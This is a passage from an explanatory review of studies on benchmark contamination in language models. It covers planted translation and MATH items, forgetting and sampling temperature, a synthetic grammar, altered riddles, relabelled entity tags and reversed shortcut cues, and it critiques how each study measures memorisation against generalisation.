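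They then trained a clean model of each size, saved it at several points, and continued training from those points with test items mixed in. The clean and contaminated runs therefore share their starting parameters and nearly all of their text, in the same order. The contaminated runs differ from one another in three respects:

- **Form:** the full pair, laid out exactly as in the test, or the source alone, or the translation alone.
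- **Time:** 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the way through training, or scattered between 30 and 90 per cent.
- **Copies:** 1, 10 or 100 of each item.

The main score is BLEU, which measures how many runs of words a machine's translation shares with a human reference. If *p*ₙ is the share of the machine's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

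where *b* is a penalty for translations that are too short. A word-for-word copy of the reference scores 100, so a model that remembers the reference gets full credit for it.

Full pairs raised the scores consistently, by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. One side alone had small effects, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In four of the translation directions, 100 late copies of the source text lowered the larger model's score by 0.5 points on average, and 100 copies of the translation raised it by 1.3. For a task like this, then, the full pair is the right thing to search for, and a search that flags an item because one side occurs somewhere will mostly flag harmless items. However, when Kocyigit and colleagues planted both sides as separate texts, the scores rose by more than with the translation alone, though by less than with full pairs,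 apparently because the models could connect some of the halves.

### Memory or better translation?

Training on test items can also teach the task itself, so a model that has read thousands of human translations may have become better at translation in general. To check for this, Kocyigit and colleagues also scored the models on the 2024 test, which they had kept out of the training data.

With 100 late copies, the larger model's score from English to German rose from 30.95 to 47.55 on the planted test and from 24.01 to 26.14 on the clean one. These gains of 16.6 and 2.1 points give a gain contrast of +14.5. The table averages the published scores in the same way over four directions: English to German, English to Russian, English to Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian. All the copies are full pairs planted late in training.

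| Parameters | Copies | Gain on planted test | Gain on clean test | Gain contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| 1 billion | 10 | +3.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| 1 billion | 100 | +6.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 |
| 8 billion | 1 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | 10 | +8.8 | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| 8 billion | 100 | +16.0 | +2.7 | +13.3 |

Two-thirds of the larger model's gain also appears on texts outside its training data after one copy, but only a sixth does after 100 copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 nearly doubles the gain on the planted test and adds almost nothing on the clean one, as we would expect if the model had already learned what it could about translation from the pairs and kept memorising them.

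These figures also help calibrate the gain contrast, because here we know what the models saw in training. A contrast close to zero means that exposure made little difference to the score. The training set could still contain every test item once.

The single-copy rows are too noisy to support strong conclusions. From English to Russian, the larger model gained more on the clean test (2.2 points) than on the planted one (1.6). Each condition has one training run, and scores also vary between checkpoints. The two tests also contain different texts, and a BLEU point at 15 is not equivalent to one at 30, as the paper acknowledges. Planting a random half of the 2023 test and scoring the other half would have given a cleaner comparison.

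### When the copies arrive

The timing of the copies changed the result a great deal. When the larger model saw 100 copies of the German-to-English pairs early in training, its score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. With late copies it finished at 47.6, compared with 33.6 for the clean model. Scattered copies tended to have the largest final effect, and they are also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data.

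Planting had no effect for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages that Kocyigit and colleagues had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. Even after 100 copies, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU on each. A model seems to need some knowledge of a language before it can memorize translations from it, so an item in the seen stratum may not have been memorized.

### Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test

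A translation is often a single sentence, but a solution in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, can run to 1,949 tokens, and a model reciting it can go wrong at any of them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted the whole MATH test set, 5,000 problems with worked solutions, in the pretraining data of models in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They used 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies. All models of a given size trained on the same total amount of text, so the copies replaced ordinary web pages.

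With up to 10 copies, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply towards its maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the models had learned any mathematics by either rewording the problems and keeping the numbers, or keeping the wording and changing the numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04 per cent for every model size and every number of training copies tested, up to 316. So the high scores came from recitation. But models this small solve almost none of the problems even when they haven't trained on them, so there was very little skill for the copies to improve. A more capable model might learn something general from the same solutions, as Olmo 3 did from the murder mysteries.

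Accuracy also hides the effect of the first few copies. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss too, which is low when a model gives high probability to the official solutions. They fitted a curve to the loss *L* as a function of the computing power *C* spent on training:

*L* = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−α)

*E* is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power grows. The estimated floor was 3.594 without copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. With a single copy, almost every model's loss was already below the floor for clean data. If that estimate is right, no amount of computing power spent on clean text could lower the loss as much as one copy of the test, though this extrapolates a long way from five small models. A single copy had no visible effect on accuracy, so an evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities may detect exposure that accuracy doesn't reveal.

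The doses in this study are very large. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies make up 2 per cent of the largest model's training text and 21 per cent of the smallest's. Only the largest model's training text is long enough to hold 3,162 copies, which fill 64 per cent of it. In the translation study, by contrast, 100 copies of every pair make up roughly 0.03 per cent of the text, if a pair takes about 100 tokens. A single mathematics test does not make up 2 per cent of any ordinary web crawl, so the threshold of 100 copies does not indicate how many copies would matter in a commercial model.

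Planted copies also match the test more closely than natural ones do. Both studies used the same layout in training as in the test, whereas copies on web pages often have a different layout, and the translation study found that layout matters.

### Forgetting the test

Most models continue training after a test item appears in their training data. Schaeffer and colleagues extended pretraining with fresh text, up to 16 times the original amount. This lowered the loss on the test solutions for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the fresh text diluted the copies of the test items.

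Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also made the models better at new problems while they forgot the stored solutions. It lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised it for models that had seen more. Yet on problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original on a contaminated benchmark could be misleading. The fine-tuned model would score lower on the seen items and higher on the unseen ones, so the overall score might make a useful method look harmful.

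Randomness in how a model chooses tokens also disrupts recitation. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token; at 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If each token of a stored solution has a probability of 99 per cent, the model reproduces 100 tokens without error 37 per cent of the time and 400 tokens only 2 per cent of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and almost to zero at 400 tokens. Across the models, the same change roughly halved scores at low contamination and divided them by as much as 40 at high contamination. An evaluator can try this on any model without retraining it. However, a model that really solves problems will also lose some accuracy, and the lightly contaminated models here were too weak to show how much.

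### New combinations of familiar words

In ordinary language, a model may give a sentence high probability because it has memorized the sentence or because the sentence follows the rules of the language. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language in which these two causes are easy to tell apart. It has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of classes A to E, in that order, and a word from class U at the beginning or the end. The words from classes A to E can be combined in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways. The models trained on 50,000 of these combinations and were tested on 5,000 others, so every test sentence used familiar words in a new combination.

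The grammar allows two million equally likely sentences, so a model that has learned only the grammar needs log₂(2,000,000) = 20.93 bits to encode one. The training set holds one million sentences, so a model that has memorized it perfectly needs log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits to encode a sentence from it. Perfect memorization saves only one bit per seen sentence, but it leaves no probability for unseen sentences, so the number of bits needed to encode them grows without limit.

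Wang and colleagues trained three small models for a million updates. Early on, all three improved on both seen and unseen combinations, moving towards the 20.93 bits that the grammar implies. The smallest model stayed near that level, but the two larger ones later favoured the seen combinations and got worse on the unseen ones. By the end, the largest model gave almost every seen sentence a higher probability than a typical unseen one. The middle model did so for about 88 per cent of seen sentences, and the smallest for a little over half.

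So the gain contrast between two checkpoints of the same model depends on when in training an evaluator takes them. It is close to zero early on and later turns positive, mostly because performance on the unseen stratum gets worse. An evaluator who looked only at the seen stratum would find a small improvement and miss this decline.

The late stage may be rare in practice. With 128 sentences per update, a million updates amount to 128 passes through the training set, far more than most text gets in pretraining. That much repetition is closer to fine-tuning a model on a small dataset for too long.

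### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and take one each. This is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead, there is no puzzle because they are four people, and a model that recalls the famous answer will be wrong.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by removing the trick from well-known riddles while changing as few words as possible. They gave each version ten times to nine language models, the newest from the first half of 2026, and gave 100 people six items each. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People answered 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones correctly. In 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on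 altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as if it had a trick.

The human results matter because an altered item can be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory. Here, people found the altered versions much easier.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asking it to continue the text word for word. The table shows the results for five of the nine models, in per cent.

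| Model | Riddles reproduced almost verbatim | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beats the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 22.9 points on the original riddles but loses to it by 22.8 on the altered versions. Testing only the famous originals would make Opus look like the better reasoner. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Opus but still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so a model can memorize an item without depending on it.

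In a more detailed analysis, the more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. Each standard deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. If famous riddles were just easy, better recall should not have hurt performance on the altered versions.

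Some of the altered items are odd questions, though. "What is not full of holes and can still hold water?" has many right answers, and "How is this possible?" is usually a sign of a puzzle. A model that treats these items as trick questions may be reasonably generalizing from the style of riddles rather than using an exact-match shortcut. The models also answered without their extended reasoning modes, so they had little opportunity to detect the change.

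### Labels replaced by letters

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each as, for example, a person, place or organisation. A language model may have memorised during pretraining that Havel is a person. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tried to break such associations by replacing the labels with the letters A to D. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", "Havel" and "Albright" are labelled B, and "Czech", which is in a miscellaneous class, is labelled D.

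Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the relabelled sentences and compared them with models fine-tuned on the original labels. On two versions of a standard dataset, with and without an explanation of the letters, the average change in F1 was between −0.17 and +0.02 points. They conclude that the models don't rely on memorised links between names and labels.

This conclusion is too strong. The models saw thousands of training sentences with the new letters, enough to learn that B means a person. A model that had stored "Havel is a person" could then label Havel as B. The experiment rules out that the models merely reproduce annotated sentences from pretraining with the old labels attached, but it doesn't rule out that they use stored knowledge about the names. For example, one model labelled "Permian" a place, where the dataset's rules call for the miscellaneous class, and Zhan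 and colleagues attribute the error to what the model knew from pretraining. Giving the people in the test sentences invented names would break the match more directly.

### The same items with the cue reversed

Altered riddles and relabelled names may not be comparable with the original items. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using the same items in every test and changing only a planted cue.

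In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Each solution ends with an opinion that it is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the writer is unsure. In the fine-tuning data, the opinion "incorrect" follows 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. Matton and colleagues made three tests from the same 2,600 solutions. The last column gives the AUROC, in per cent, that a grader would get by ignoring the mathematics and relying on the link between opinion and correctness in the training data.

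| Test | Right solutions with the opinion "incorrect" | Wrong solutions with it | AUROC from the opinion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to training | 5% | 95% | 95 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Reversed | 95% | 5% | 5 |

On the reversed test, six fine-tuned models averaged 6.2 per cent when trained on all of the text and 7.7 per cent when trained only on the verdict. Both figures are barely above the 5 per cent scored by a grader that ignores the solution. Models without fine-tuning scored 11.3 per cent, so they already tended to agree with the user's opinion before fine-tuning.

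The models could still use the information in a solution to grade it, but the opinion had overridden that information. When Matton and colleagues presented each solution with all three opinions in turn and averaged the verdicts, the models trained on all of the text rose from 6.2 to 70.0 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for models fine-tuned on balanced data.

A second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with the person's gender as the cue. The fine-tuned models scored 27.1 and 37.8 per cent on the reversed test, well above the roughly 5 per cent that gender alone would give. A cue of the same strength did less harm when the rest of the text made the answer easier to find. This task needed more editing because another language model had to rewrite some biographies to change the gender, and the rewriting may have changed other things too.

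These tests measure a general cue rather than the recall of one stored pair, but the same design would also work for testing recall. An experimenter could randomly split the test pairs into three groups, then add the first to the training data with true labels, add the second with false labels, and leave the third out. Recall would raise the score on the first group and lower it on the second, whereas better legal or mathematical judgement would raise it on all three.
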